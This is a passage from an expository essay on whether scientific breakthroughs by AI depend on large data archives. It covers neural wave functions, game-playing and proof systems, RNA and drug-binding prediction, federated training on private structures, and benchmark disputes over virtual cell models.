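Pfau, Spencer and colleagues (2019), in *Ab-Initio Solution of the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation with Deep Neural Networks*, showed that DeepMind's version of this method was more accurate than other trial wave functions on a range of atoms and small molecules. Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation*, extended the approach to molecules of up to 12 atoms, including benzene, with errors below 1 kilojoule per mole. They also calculated the energy barrier to rearranging the bonds in cyclobutadiene, a ring of four carbon atoms. Experimental estimates had ranged from 1.6 to 10 kilocalories per mole, and earlier theoretical estimates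 from 3 to 20. The networks gave 9.2, within 0.3 of the best results from two quite different methods.

This is the clearest evidence against the archive claim, because the network needs no examples and takes no actions. Physicists needed experiments to establish the Schrödinger equation, but they don't need new ones for each molecule. The achievement is narrower than AlphaFold 2's, since each calculation solves one arrangement of one molecule's atoms. Computing time also grows as about the fifth power of the number of electrons, so doubling the electrons makes the calculation more than 30 times as long.

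### Games and proofs

The rules of a game can determine the score. AlphaZero starts with a network with random parameters and plays against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible moves. The network learns to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search preferred, which improves the search in later games.

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, applies the same idea to mathematics. It treats the search for a faster way to multiply two matrices as a single-player game. Simple algebra can check whether a method always gives the right product, so AlphaTensor doesn't need a collection of good methods to copy. For four-by-four matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a method with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the previous best.

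DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) uses rules to generate its training examples. In a triangle ABC where AB and AC are equal, one can prove that the angles at B and C are equal by marking the midpoint D of BC and drawing AD, which splits the triangle into two with matching sides. D isn't in the theorem's statement, so a solver has to think of adding it.

AlphaGeometry's network learned this skill from about 100 million examples that a program had produced from random diagrams. The program deduced whatever it could about each diagram and traced every conclusion back to the points and lines it depended on. The network learned to suggest the points and lines, like D, that a proof needed but the theorem did not mention. On a new problem, the network suggests a point or line to add, a deduction program draws every conclusion it can, and the two repeat this until they reach a proof or run out of attempts.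 The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems without having trained on any human proofs.

### How much agency these systems have

| System | What supplies or checks the answers | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Force models trained on OMol25 | DFT | Predicts energies and forces |
| Neural-network wave functions | The Schrödinger equation | Returns the value of ψ for given positions |
| GNoME | DFT | Predicts energies, and uses them to choose the next calculations |
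| AlphaGeometry | Rules of deduction | Searches for a proof |
| AlphaZero and AlphaTensor | Rules of a game or of algebra | Chooses moves in order to win |

The force models and wave functions are clearly non-agentic. So is GNoME's network, but the procedure around it is a simple form of active learning, which means using earlier measurements (here, calculations) to choose the next one. AlphaZero and AlphaTensor, like AlphaGo, are agents within their games, and AlphaGeometry is an agent when it searches for a proof. But their choices affect only a board, an algorithm or a diagram, and they have no goals outside it. They are evidence that some hard problems need search, but not that solving those problems requires an AI with goals in the physical world.

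The mathematics of autumn 2026 was much more agentic. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. It took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step.

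No collection of measured flows could have settled this question, and the agents didn't need one. Large language models learn from the writings of earlier mathematicians, but those did not contain the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that an exact checker can replace measured answers. It is no evidence that a non-agentic system could have found the proof, but it also doesn't establish that agents were necessary, because Lean would accept the same proof from a network that wrote it out in a single pass.

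Results can be checked unusually quickly in mathematics. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note that a proof checker responds within seconds. A DFT calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for a material's stability, and trying to make the material can take months. They accept that AI can be autonomous in mathematics but doubt that today's agents can be in the natural sciences.

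### Where simulation fails

A simulator can replace measurements only if it is accurate and fast enough to run many times. The computing time for DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and the largest systems in OMol25 have 350 atoms. A bacterium has roughly 100 billion atoms. If the cube rule held at that size, a single DFT calculation for the whole cell would take about 10²⁵ times as much computing time as one for 350 atoms, and it would cover only one instant.

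Networks trained on DFT run much faster than DFT itself, which makes larger and longer simulations possible. They also reproduce DFT's errors, and they may be wrong about interactions that the small training fragments didn't contain. Even a perfect simulator would need the starting position of every molecule in the cell, which nobody can measure. Weather forecasting is easier because equations for air and heat work reasonably well on a coarse grid, without tracking molecules. Biologists have no equally reliable equations for a whole cell.

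The same difficulty can arise with materials, at a smaller scale. GNoME's crystals include 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which could be useful in solid-state batteries. But Bisht and colleagues point out that boundaries between crystal grains, impurities that form during heating, and metal filaments that grow through the material can all spoil a battery, even if the ideal crystal conducts well. No single easily computed quantity covers all of these, so a chemist still has to make the material and test it.

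## RNA and drug binding: a clear score but few data

RNA folding and drug binding come close to a controlled test of the claim that breakthroughs depend on a large data archive. Developers use networks related to AlphaFold 2's for both and score predictions by how far the predicted atoms lie from the measured ones, but the PDB holds far fewer examples of either. But the evolutionary evidence is also weaker than it is for protein shapes, so either shortage could explain a poor result. Adding structures while changing nothing else would separate the two explanations, and five drug companies did this in 2026.

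### RNA and its short archive

RNA is a chain of units that each carry one of four bases (A, C, G or U). Some RNA molecules carry instructions for making proteins, while others fold into a specific shape and do a job in the cell. When Ahdritz and colleagues published OpenFold, only 1,664 RNA structures were known, a little over 1% of the number of protein structures used to train AlphaFold 2.

The 1,664 RNA structures are limited by their lack of variety as well as their number. Many are repeats of a few well-studied kinds, such as transfer RNA and ribosomal RNA. By contrast, when Ahdritz and colleagues trained an OpenFold network on only 1,000 protein chains, drawn at random from a varied archive, it did about as well as the system that won CASP in 2018.

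Evolutionary data are also less informative for RNA than for proteins. G pairs with C, and A with U, so correlated mutations show which stretches of an RNA pair to form helices. They show much less about how the helices pack against each other, because those contacts often involve only a few bases, or the backbone, which is the same at every position. One position can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about another, compared with log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits for amino acids. Related RNAs are also hard to find, because an RNA can change most of its bases while the same positions stay paired.

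CASP added RNA targets in 2022. Rhiju Das and colleagues assessed predictions from 42 groups for 12 targets. They found that none of the top four groups had used deep learning and that the deep-learning entries were significantly worse. Two years later, DeepMind reported that AlphaFold 3 beat other automated methods on ten of those targets, but not the 2022 winner, which relied on human experts.

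The 2024 round had 42 targets made of RNA or DNA. One of its measures was the TM-score:

TM = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

L is the number of units in the chain, dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of unit i, and d₀ is a tolerance that depends on the length. A unit in the right place counts as 1, and one that is off by d₀ counts as a half. Rachael Kretsch and colleagues, who assessed the round, report that no prediction scored above 0.8 for a natural RNA whose structure was new. The three best groups were all human experts, although the automated servers had improved. Accuracy depended mostly on whether the PDB held a similar structure for entrants to copy, and after allowing for this, Kretsch and colleagues saw no notable progress since earlier contests. A bacterial RNA called OLE was a partial exception, because some entrants predicted it well without a template,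 apparently by using the alignment.

A 2025 contest on the website Kaggle drew more than 1,700 teams and tested their programs on 43 unreleased structures. The top three programs roughly matched the CASP winners. The best one searched the PDB for similar structures to copy and used no deep learning, which resembles how protein prediction worked before 2018.

By 2025, RNA structure prediction had a good score and regular blind tests, but no breakthrough like AlphaFold 2. That supports the archive claim, though the thin alignments could explain much of the failure. Network design and training also matter. OpenFold describes its first preview of OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, as the only model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, though competing models could train on the same public structures.

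### How a co-folding model places a drug

Most drugs are small molecules that bind in a pocket on the surface of a protein. Chemists call any molecule that binds this way a ligand, and call its position and orientation in the pocket its pose. A co-folding model takes the protein's sequence and a list of the ligand's atoms and bonds, and predicts the structure they form together. Older programs, known as docking programs, start from a known protein structure and try to fit the ligand into it.

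AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, and most of its successors work in much the same way. During training, a program takes a measured structure x, shifts all its atoms at random, and has the network estimate where they were. In simplified form the loss is

L = |D(x + σε) − x|²

where ε is the random noise, σ is its size and D is the network's estimate. To make a prediction, the program starts with the atoms of protein and ligand in random positions and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the sequence and the alignment. Different random starts give different candidates, which the network ranks by its own confidence.

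The usual test of a pose is to lay the predicted pocket over the measured one and calculate the root-mean-square error in the positions of the ligand's atoms. A pose passes if the error is at most 2 ångströms. If 15 of a ligand's 20 atoms are 1 ångström out of place and the other five are 4 ångströms out, the error is √((15 × 1² + 5 × 4²)/20), or about 2.2 ångströms, so the pose fails. A second measure applies lDDT to the distances between the ligand and the protein atoms around it, usually with a pass mark of 0.8. The program PoseBusters also checks whether the pose is physically possible, for instance whether its bonds have sensible lengths and no atoms overlap.

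The score is about as clear as GDT_TS, but the data are scarce. Apheris, the Berlin company that coordinated the drug companies' experiment, reports on its page *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* that only about 10,600 of the PDB's 240,000 structures contain an approved or investigational drug. About 3,000 of these were added after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. Evolutionary data don't make up for the shortage, because a newly invented molecule has no history of compensating mutations with its target.

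AlphaFold 3 places more than 75% of ligands within 2 ångströms on the public PoseBusters benchmark, and several rival models have similar reported accuracy. These results may not hold for a new drug if the test data closely resemble the training data.

### Accuracy far from the training set

Peter Škrinjar and colleagues at the University of Basel tested this with the Runs N' Poses benchmark. According to Apheris, it contains 2,600 structures published after the models' training cutoffs, and a prediction must pass both the 2-ångström test and the 0.8 test. The team also measured how closely each structure resembles its nearest match in the training data, by comparing their pockets and the shape and chemical features of the ligands inside them.

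All four co-folding models tested were highly accurate for close matches to their training data, but accuracy fell steeply as similarity decreased. The researchers concluded that the models largely memorise poses. Accuracy was somewhat higher for ligands that appear in many different pockets in the training data, such as the helper molecules many enzymes use, than for those seen in only one.

When performance falls steeply on unfamiliar pockets, a benchmark full of close matches to the training data can make the problem look nearly solved. The fall does not prove memorisation, since any method that learns from examples does worse on unfamiliar ones, and unfamiliar pockets may also be harder in themselves.

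More training data did not necessarily help with unfamiliar targets. The *OF3p2 technical report* compares the second preview of OpenFold3 with Boltz-2, an open model trained on more data. The two performed about equally overall on a version of Runs N' Poses. Judged on each model's top-ranked candidate, Boltz-2 was slightly ahead on targets that resembled the training set, while OpenFold3 seemed ahead on the least similar ones.

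A chemist with an unusual target can at least look for signs that a prediction may be wrong. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) proposes using agreement between predicted structures as a guide to which of them are right, drawing on Runs N' Poses results for six models.

### ATP in a ruined pocket

Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill, also at Basel, tried to find out more directly what the models had learned. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein–ligand interactions* (2025), they altered the residues in the enzyme CDK2 that hold ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, in place.

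They first replaced all those residues with glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom. This removes nearly all the contacts that hold the ATP, yet AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models still put the ATP in the same place. Next they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and water-repelling and should fill the pocket. The predictions shifted in some models but still favoured the original site, and some predictions contained overlapping atoms. Replacing the residues with chemically dissimilar ones also made little difference.

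The result is striking, but the models could not output "ATP doesn't bind", because a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere. After the glycine substitutions, the old pocket may still be the largest hole available. The alignment also still points to an ATP-binding enzyme, as it did when Feldman and colleagues scrambled whole proteins. The overlapping atoms are a clearer error, because two atoms cannot occupy the same space wherever the ligand is placed.

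Based on this experiment, Masters and colleagues want developers to build physical and chemical knowledge into the models. NetEase's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article about drug companies' private data, instead traces the result to too little training data.

### Five companies' private structures

Drug companies have measured large numbers of protein–ligand structures that they never published. AbbVie, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda used 20,167 of theirs to further train OpenFold3's second preview. By Apheris's count, this roughly tripled the number of drug-related structures available for training. The companies called the resulting model AISB-1-Fed.

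No company showed its structures to another. Each trained a copy of the network on its own computers, and a central program regularly collected the copies' settings and combined them:

θ = Σ wₖθₖ

Here θₖ stands for the settings from company k, and wₖ is that company's weight in the average. If five copies with equal weights have values of 0.30, 0.34, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.28 for one setting, all five continue from 0.32. This method is called federated learning. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that the companies averaged their copies after every ten updates, using 80 processors for close to a month. They first had to agree on file formats, quality thresholds and how to divide the data.

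The companies tested the network on 1,056 structures they had held out, and counted only each model's top-ranked candidate. The figures for OpenFold3 and AISB-1-Fed come from Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, and those for Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the comparison, come from NetEase.

| Model | Private structures used in training | Interface scores 0.8 or more | Pose within 2 ångströms |
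|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 Preview 2 | 0 | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | 0 | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| AISB-1-Fed | 20,167 | 52.1% | 46.8% |

To check whether the improvement came from further training alone, the companies trained a control from the same starting network using only public PDB structures up to November 2025. It did clearly worse than AISB-1-Fed. Since both networks had the same design, the private structures must have caused most of the difference. This is strong evidence that a shortage of measurements was limiting the predictor's accuracy.

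How far the improvement extends depends on how similar the test structures were to the new training data. Each company chose test projects that were unlikely to appear in the others' training sets. This limits overlap between companies, but does less to prevent a test compound from closely resembling one in the same company's training data. Drug projects produce many similar compounds because chemists usually improve a promising one by changing a few atoms at a time.

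AISB-1-Fed also beat every version trained on one company's data alone, but it could have done so without being any better at unfamiliar targets. If training helped only on test structures that resembled something from the same company, a network trained on one company's data would improve on roughly a fifth of the test, while the joint network would improve on all of it and win easily. It would be more useful to break down the gain by each test structure's distance from the 20,167 structures, as in Runs N' Poses.

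In an earlier example from Apheris, OpenFold3 placed a ligand wrongly, then placed it correctly after further training on related structures. The corrected pose seemed to combine parts of two very similar complexes in the added data. Training on such close relatives gives a chemist the help needed to improve a known series of compounds, but it may not help at all with a first compound against a new target.

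One result suggests that the network learned about more than ligand binding. On 443 test complexes with several protein chains, 62.6% of its predicted protein–protein interfaces passed, compared with about 40% for the public models, although the companies had not trained for this. Memorised ligand poses can't explain the improvement, but the network might have done better because it had trained on the same or similar proteins.

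Even with the private data, more than half of the first-ranked poses were wrong. That data added about 20,000 well-chosen structures, twice the 10,000 chains with which OpenFold nearly reached its peak on single proteins in short training runs. This suggests that drug binding is harder to learn than protein folding.

### One protease and two polymerases

OpenBind, a British project that publishes protein–ligand structures, tested its first model, OpenBind-0, on several proteins, and the results varied widely between them. The model uses OpenFold3's architecture and PDB data up to June 2025 (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). Most of its results are top-25 success rates, which count a target as solved if any of 25 candidates is right.

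This rule is generous. If each of 25 candidates had an independent 10% chance of being right, at least one would be right about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵), but a chemist without the measured structure wouldn't know which one.

On the 2A protease of enterovirus A71, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce, OpenBind-0 had a top-25 rate of 92.2%. Its first-ranked candidate was right 73.8% of the time, so having many attempts only partly explains the high rate. On FatA, an enzyme that helps make fatty acids, OpenBind-0's top-25 rate was 28.2%, about double that of OpenFold3's preview, while ByteDance's Protenix reached 39.4%. On the RNA polymerases that copy the genetic material of dengue and Zika, OpenBind-0's rate was only 7.7% for dengue and 6.7% for Zika.

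Similarity to the training data is part of the explanation. The polymerase structures were unlike those in the training set, and the models often chose the wrong pocket or gave the right one the wrong shape. The protease is a less clear case, because a model trained on the PDB up to mid-2025 may well have seen similar complexes. Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026) describes its structures as new and absent from public training sets, but OpenBind measured them on a close relative, the 2A protease of coxsackievirus A16. British researchers had already published a search for small molecules that bind to this protein in 2024.

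OpenBind also continued training on structures of fragments, which are very small molecules that bind to parts of a pocket, from the same targets. If a lack of examples were the only problem, this should have helped most with the targets the model had seen least. It helped with the protease, helped modestly with FatA and hardly helped with the polymerases, according to Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenBind Online*. The polymerases' pockets are flexible, so a larger molecule may bind to a pocket shape that doesn't appear in the fragment structures. Twenty thousand structures from many drug projects did improve predictions on average.

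Better methods can raise scores without new data for the target. The drug company Genesis (2026) reports that its Pearl system, when given the pocket's location, had an 85% success rate on the protease without training on that protein. The company credits a stronger base model and new techniques for generating predictions. Conventional docking almost never succeeded when it started from the protein's structure without a ligand. Docking programs do far better when they start from the pocket shape measured with the ligand in place, so most of the difficulty lies in predicting how the pocket changes shape.

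IsoDDE, from DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, is the most impressive of the commercial systems and the hardest to interpret. Isomorphic announced in February 2026 that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult set of unfamiliar protein–ligand structures, but it did not publish the method. Michael Schaarschmidt, its director of machine learning, told Callaway (2026) that the company uses public and synthetic data and tries to license more. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because the Boltz team was also seeing large gains from public data. Without the method or a version trained only on public structures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of IsoDDE's improvement came from its data and how much from its design.

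### Missing physics or missing examples

Some researchers think more structures will not solve the underlying problem. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physics-informed deep learning* that networks trained only on data can produce physically improbable structures. They recommend building physical principles into the networks' inputs, their architecture and the checks on their output.

OpenBind-0 offers direct evidence for part of this. Its developers added rules that push the atoms towards chemically sensible arrangements while the program removes the noise. On structures published after the training cutoff, the share of poses that were both accurate and physically possible rose from 48% to 61%, without any new measurements. But the rules mainly repair poses that are already nearly right. They can stop two atoms from overlapping, but they don't help the network identify which of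 two plausible pockets a drug is more likely to bind to.

That choice depends on energy, and physical methods can help here too. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* also considers hundreds of molecules that laboratories had tested against three other proteins. Docking scores, which come from approximate physical formulas, were better than AlphaFold 3's confidence in its poses at separating the molecules that bound from those that didn't. So were Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength, which come from a network trained on measured strengths. Docking and co-folding scores each carried some independent information, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

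Boltz-2's result suggests that the two diagnoses overlap. AlphaFold 3 learned about ligands almost entirely from complexes that had formed and stayed together long enough to be measured. Those structures don't show ATP failing to bind to a ruined pocket, much as the PDB has few proteins that unfold after a mutation. A network could lack this piece of physics because its training data lacks the relevant examples. The structures also leave out the water and ions that surround proteins in cells, as Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* points out.

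AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are now training models on a different kind of data. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* says they will combine structures and measured binding strengths with results from large screening experiments, including many molecules that did not bind. The companies expect the final models in early 2027. Repeating the Basel experiment on these models would be a good test of the rival diagnoses. If they predict much weaker binding once the ATP pocket is gone, a lack of data at least partly explains why earlier models missed the physics.

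## Cell models: many data but no agreed score

Biologists who predict how a cell will respond to a change have measurements from hundreds of millions of cells but disagree about how to score a prediction. Those who predict RNA folding or drug binding have the opposite problem. Many biologists who work on cell responses hope to build a "virtual cell", a program that predicts what any kind of cell will do when someone switches off one of its genes or adds a drug. Most of these programs are non-agentic, like AlphaFold 2. They take a description of the cell and the change and return the expected activity of each gene.

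### Counting RNA in single cells

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the number of RNA copies roughly measures how active the gene is. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, researchers turn down a different gene in each group of cells, usually with a version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They then count the RNA from thousands of genes in every cell, including untreated controls.

Counting the RNA destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after treatment and compare group averages instead. If a gene averages 8 copies in the control cells and 2 in the treated cells, its change is log₂(2/8), or −2. A prediction is a list of such numbers, one for each gene.

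The collections are large. Tahoe-100M, which Tahoe Therapeutics released in 2025, covers about 100 million cells, mostly treated with drugs. In January 2026 the company announced a successor with more than 120 million cells and 225,000 drug-patient combinations, over four times as many as Tahoe-100M.

Even so, the data cover only a small share of the possible combinations. The body has thousands of cell types. Testing just 1,000 of them with 1,000 drugs at three doses and four time points would mean 12 million combinations, and 225,000 is less than 2% of that. Testing the drugs in pairs would multiply the total by about 500. The new collection averages roughly 530 cells per combination, so covering the 12 million at that rate would take more than 6 billion cells.

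Many other cells in the archives were never disturbed. Geneformer, an early cell model from 2023, was trained on about 30 million cells that earlier studies had taken from organs such as the eyes, lungs and kidneys, according to Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026). These data show which genes tend to be active together, but not what happens when one of them is turned down.

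### Deep learning against simple addition

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately crude methods. Five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), which are networks that learn from a large general dataset before developers adapt them to particular tasks. The other two were GEARS and CPA.

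The first test used leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had boosted the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted gene activity for the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits of the pairs. Their main measure was the distance between predicted and measured activity across the 1,000 most active genes, √Σ(ŷ_g − y_g)².

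One of the crude methods just added up the effects of the two single genes:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_control

If a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale is 5 in the controls, 6 after boosting gene A and 4.5 after boosting gene B, the prediction for boosting both is 6 + 4.5 − 5, or 5.5. This method used no data on any pair, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

Adding the separate effects of two genes cannot predict an interaction, where the genes together do something those effects don't suggest. A good model should be most useful for predicting these interactions. The data contained 5,035 of them among 124,000 possibilities, but no model found them better than a method that always predicted no change from the controls.

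The second test asked for the effects of genes that the models had never seen anyone turn down, using three data sets from two cell lines (populations of cells that keep growing in the laboratory). Here the crude methods were the average of all the training responses and a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y holds the activity of every gene under every change, and b is each gene's average. G holds ten numbers describing each measured gene, P holds ten describing each gene that was turned down, and W determines how the two sets combine. None of the deep models tested consistently beat either method.

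For this task, the best predictor was the same linear model with P taken from a modest number of experiments on a different cell line. Training on millions of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random numbers.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care to be fair. They asked the models' developers to check their code, and when CPA's developers sent a correction that made the results worse, the team kept the original version. But they used only four data sets, all from cancer cells, and did not remove experiments that might have failed to alter the intended gene. Their result is strong evidence against those models on those tasks, but weaker evidence about cell models in general.

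### A low error from an empty prediction

Average error can favour a useless prediction, even though it looks like a natural score. Suppose turning down a gene changes the activity of only 2 genes out of 100. Prediction A is that no gene changes. Prediction B has the right two genes and the right directions, but exaggerates both changes and is slightly off for the other 98 genes. Prediction A can have the lower average error, even though it misses both changes.

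| | Measured change | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | +2 | 0 | +3 |
| Gene 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Each of the other 98 genes | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Average absolute error | | 0.04 | 0.118 |

A's error is about a third of B's, although a biologist who wants to know what the gene does would learn nothing from A.

A common alternative, Pearson delta, is the correlation between the predicted and measured changes. It would rate B highly, but it can also give a high score to a program that tells the biologist nothing about any particular gene. Suppose that turning down any gene stresses the cell and raises the same nine stress genes by 2, along with one further gene that differs each time. A program that predicts only the stress response, whichever gene is turned down, gets a correlation of 0.94 across the 100 genes.

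This happens with real data. *Systema*, a 2025 framework from Ramon Viñas Torné and colleagues, found that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten data sets. It instead measures each response against the average treated cell rather than the untreated one. In the invented example, this removes the stress genes from the comparison, and the program gets almost no credit.

### Blaming the measures and blaming the data

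Defenders of deep learning argue that the crude methods won because of such flaws. *PerturBench* (2024), a platform for comparing models, objects that the critical studies, including the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, used only mean squared error. But the published version of their paper also used Pearson delta and several sets of genes, and got the same overall result. As the example shows, though, Pearson delta can also score an average too highly.

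Miller and colleagues give a more specific reply in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attributing the poor results largely to the measures. In *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, giovannipalla explains the proposed solution, which is to weight each gene by how much it actually changed. If genes 1 and 2 in the table share all the weight, A's error becomes 2 and B's becomes 1, so the useful prediction scores better.

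However, weighting can hide errors. A third prediction that matched B on genes 1 and 2 but put every other gene at +3 would also have an error of 1, despite 98 false alarms. Miller and colleagues work at Shift Bioscience, a company that develops cell models. Beating an uninformative baseline such as the average is also easier than beating a good linear model.

Other researchers blame the data. Csendes and colleagues found that responses in the commonly used data sets differ too little from one gene to another to test a model properly, according to *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026). The company Turbine points to bias in the measured effects when experiments have different numbers of cells, in *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026). If so, part of what the models fail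 to predict may come from this bias rather than from biology.

The 2026 results have not settled the matter. Panagopoulos and colleagues compared eight methods on six data sets, and the best overall was a random forest, which averages many simple decision trees, using a public catalogue of what each gene does. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) introduced a deep model that outperformed the other deep models at predicting responses in an unfamiliar cell line. Its Pearson delta was 0.460, compared with 0.515 for a linear model.

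Which model wins also depends on the score used. *VCBench* (2026) lists 26 scores for the same kind of prediction. One of them, precision, is calculated over a chosen number of genes. When Panagopoulos and colleagues raised that number from 50 to as many as 4,000, the winning model changed in 86.7% of comparisons.

They traced much of this to a statistical artefact. Many models predict one average cell, but the usual test for whether a gene has changed needs a group of cells, so the scoring program copies the prediction to make one. The test then treats 100 identical copies as 100 independent cells. With 100 control cells, copying inflates the test statistic by a factor of about 7.6, which makes tiny predicted changes look statistically significant. Across 621 million pairs of an altered gene and a measured gene, 67% were counted as significant.

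### The Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, tried to create an equivalent of CASP for cell models. For its first contest, it reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, a cell type that was rare in the existing training data, and measured about 1,000 cells for each gene. Entrants received the results for 150 genes to train their models and could test them on another 50 through a public ranking. Predictions for the remaining 100 genes decided the winners, as BiopharmaTrend (2025) reported at the launch. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

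The score combined three measures, each relative to the performance of a simple average. The first was average error, and the second was whether a prediction identified the right set of changed genes. The third, the perturbation discrimination score, compared each prediction with the measured effects of all the genes in the test. A prediction scored 1 if it was closest to the effect of the right gene, and random guesses averaged about 0.5.

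Scaling up a model's predictions could improve its discrimination score, a weakness that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*. Suppose turning down gene X changes two measured genes by (4, 0), and turning down gene Y changes them by (0, 1). A model predicts (1, 0) for X, which has the right direction but is too small. If distance is the sum of the differences for the two measured genes, the prediction is 3 away from X and 2 away from Y, so it counts as a mistake. Multiplied by 100, the prediction becomes (100, 0), which is 96 away from X and 101 away from Y, so it counts as correct even though the predicted change is 25 times too large.

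Average error should have penalized this exaggeration. But according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all entrants did worse than the simple average on this measure, and there was no penalty for doing so. They could therefore ignore it and concentrate on the other two measures.

Liu and colleagues used scaling in their own entry, which came third. They argue that scaling is not a hack, because any score based on such distances mixes direction with size, and scaling up the predictions makes direction count for more. They also argue that the score should measure direction, which is easier to reproduce than size. Two standard ways of processing the same raw counts gave effects with similar directions but substantially different sizes. This is a reasonable defence of scoring direction, but then size should not affect the score at all. They suggest either ignoring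 size or fixing the size of every prediction before comparing it.

Some entrants used a cruder trick to raise both remaining scores, submitting raw counts for control cells and logarithms for treated cells, as claudiachu99 recounts in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*. A count of 50 becomes about 4 on a logarithmic scale, so the difference in units can look like a change in gene activity. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that transformed random data sometimes scored higher than the top models.

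Arc did not want to change the rules halfway through, so it added a prize for the best average rank on seven measures. A team from Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won it. BioMap Research won the main contest with a model that combined deep learning with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. A regression method from 1970 came 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

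### New rules and new cells in 2026

Arc made the second contest harder to game and closer to what biologists need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a final ranking based on six measures and a test on unfamiliar cells. Entrants saw six cell lines only in their undisturbed state and had to predict how turning down genes would affect them. Three lines were used for practice and three for the final. Arc supplied no training set, but teams could use any other data.

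DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results of the Arc virtual cell competition, lists the sequencing company Illumina as the winner with 0.4399 points. The next six teams scored within 0.02 points of each other, the highest at 0.3348. Every leading team whose method is known started from responses already measured in other cells, then adjusted them. This was possible because 298 of the 300 genes had already been tested in two widely used cell lines.

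Illumina's lead is the best evidence here that more data help even while the score is in dispute. Its Billion Cell Atlas records the effects of altering genes in more than 200 cell lines. But nobody has trained Illumina's method without the atlas, so its statistical methods may account for part of its lead. Two independent researchers came second using only published data, which they had carefully made comparable across 128 studies. The drug company Xaira Therapeutics came third with the help of X-Cell, a model with 4.9 billion parameters that it had introduced in March as the largest of its kind. Xaira's team also used measured responses to correct the model's output.

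In Arc's own analysis, as summarised by DeepTech深科技, when researchers turned down the same gene in different practice cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. The top ten models predicted more uniform responses, with similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, so they had learned mainly what cells have in common. Real experiments typically changed 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted changes in about 500. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said the models did not yet add much beyond looking up the result in another cell line.

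A broader score made it harder to win by exaggeration, but a detail as small as how a team turned its predicted averages into individual cells could still change its score by 0.004 points, about twice the gap between third and fourth place.

### What the prediction is for

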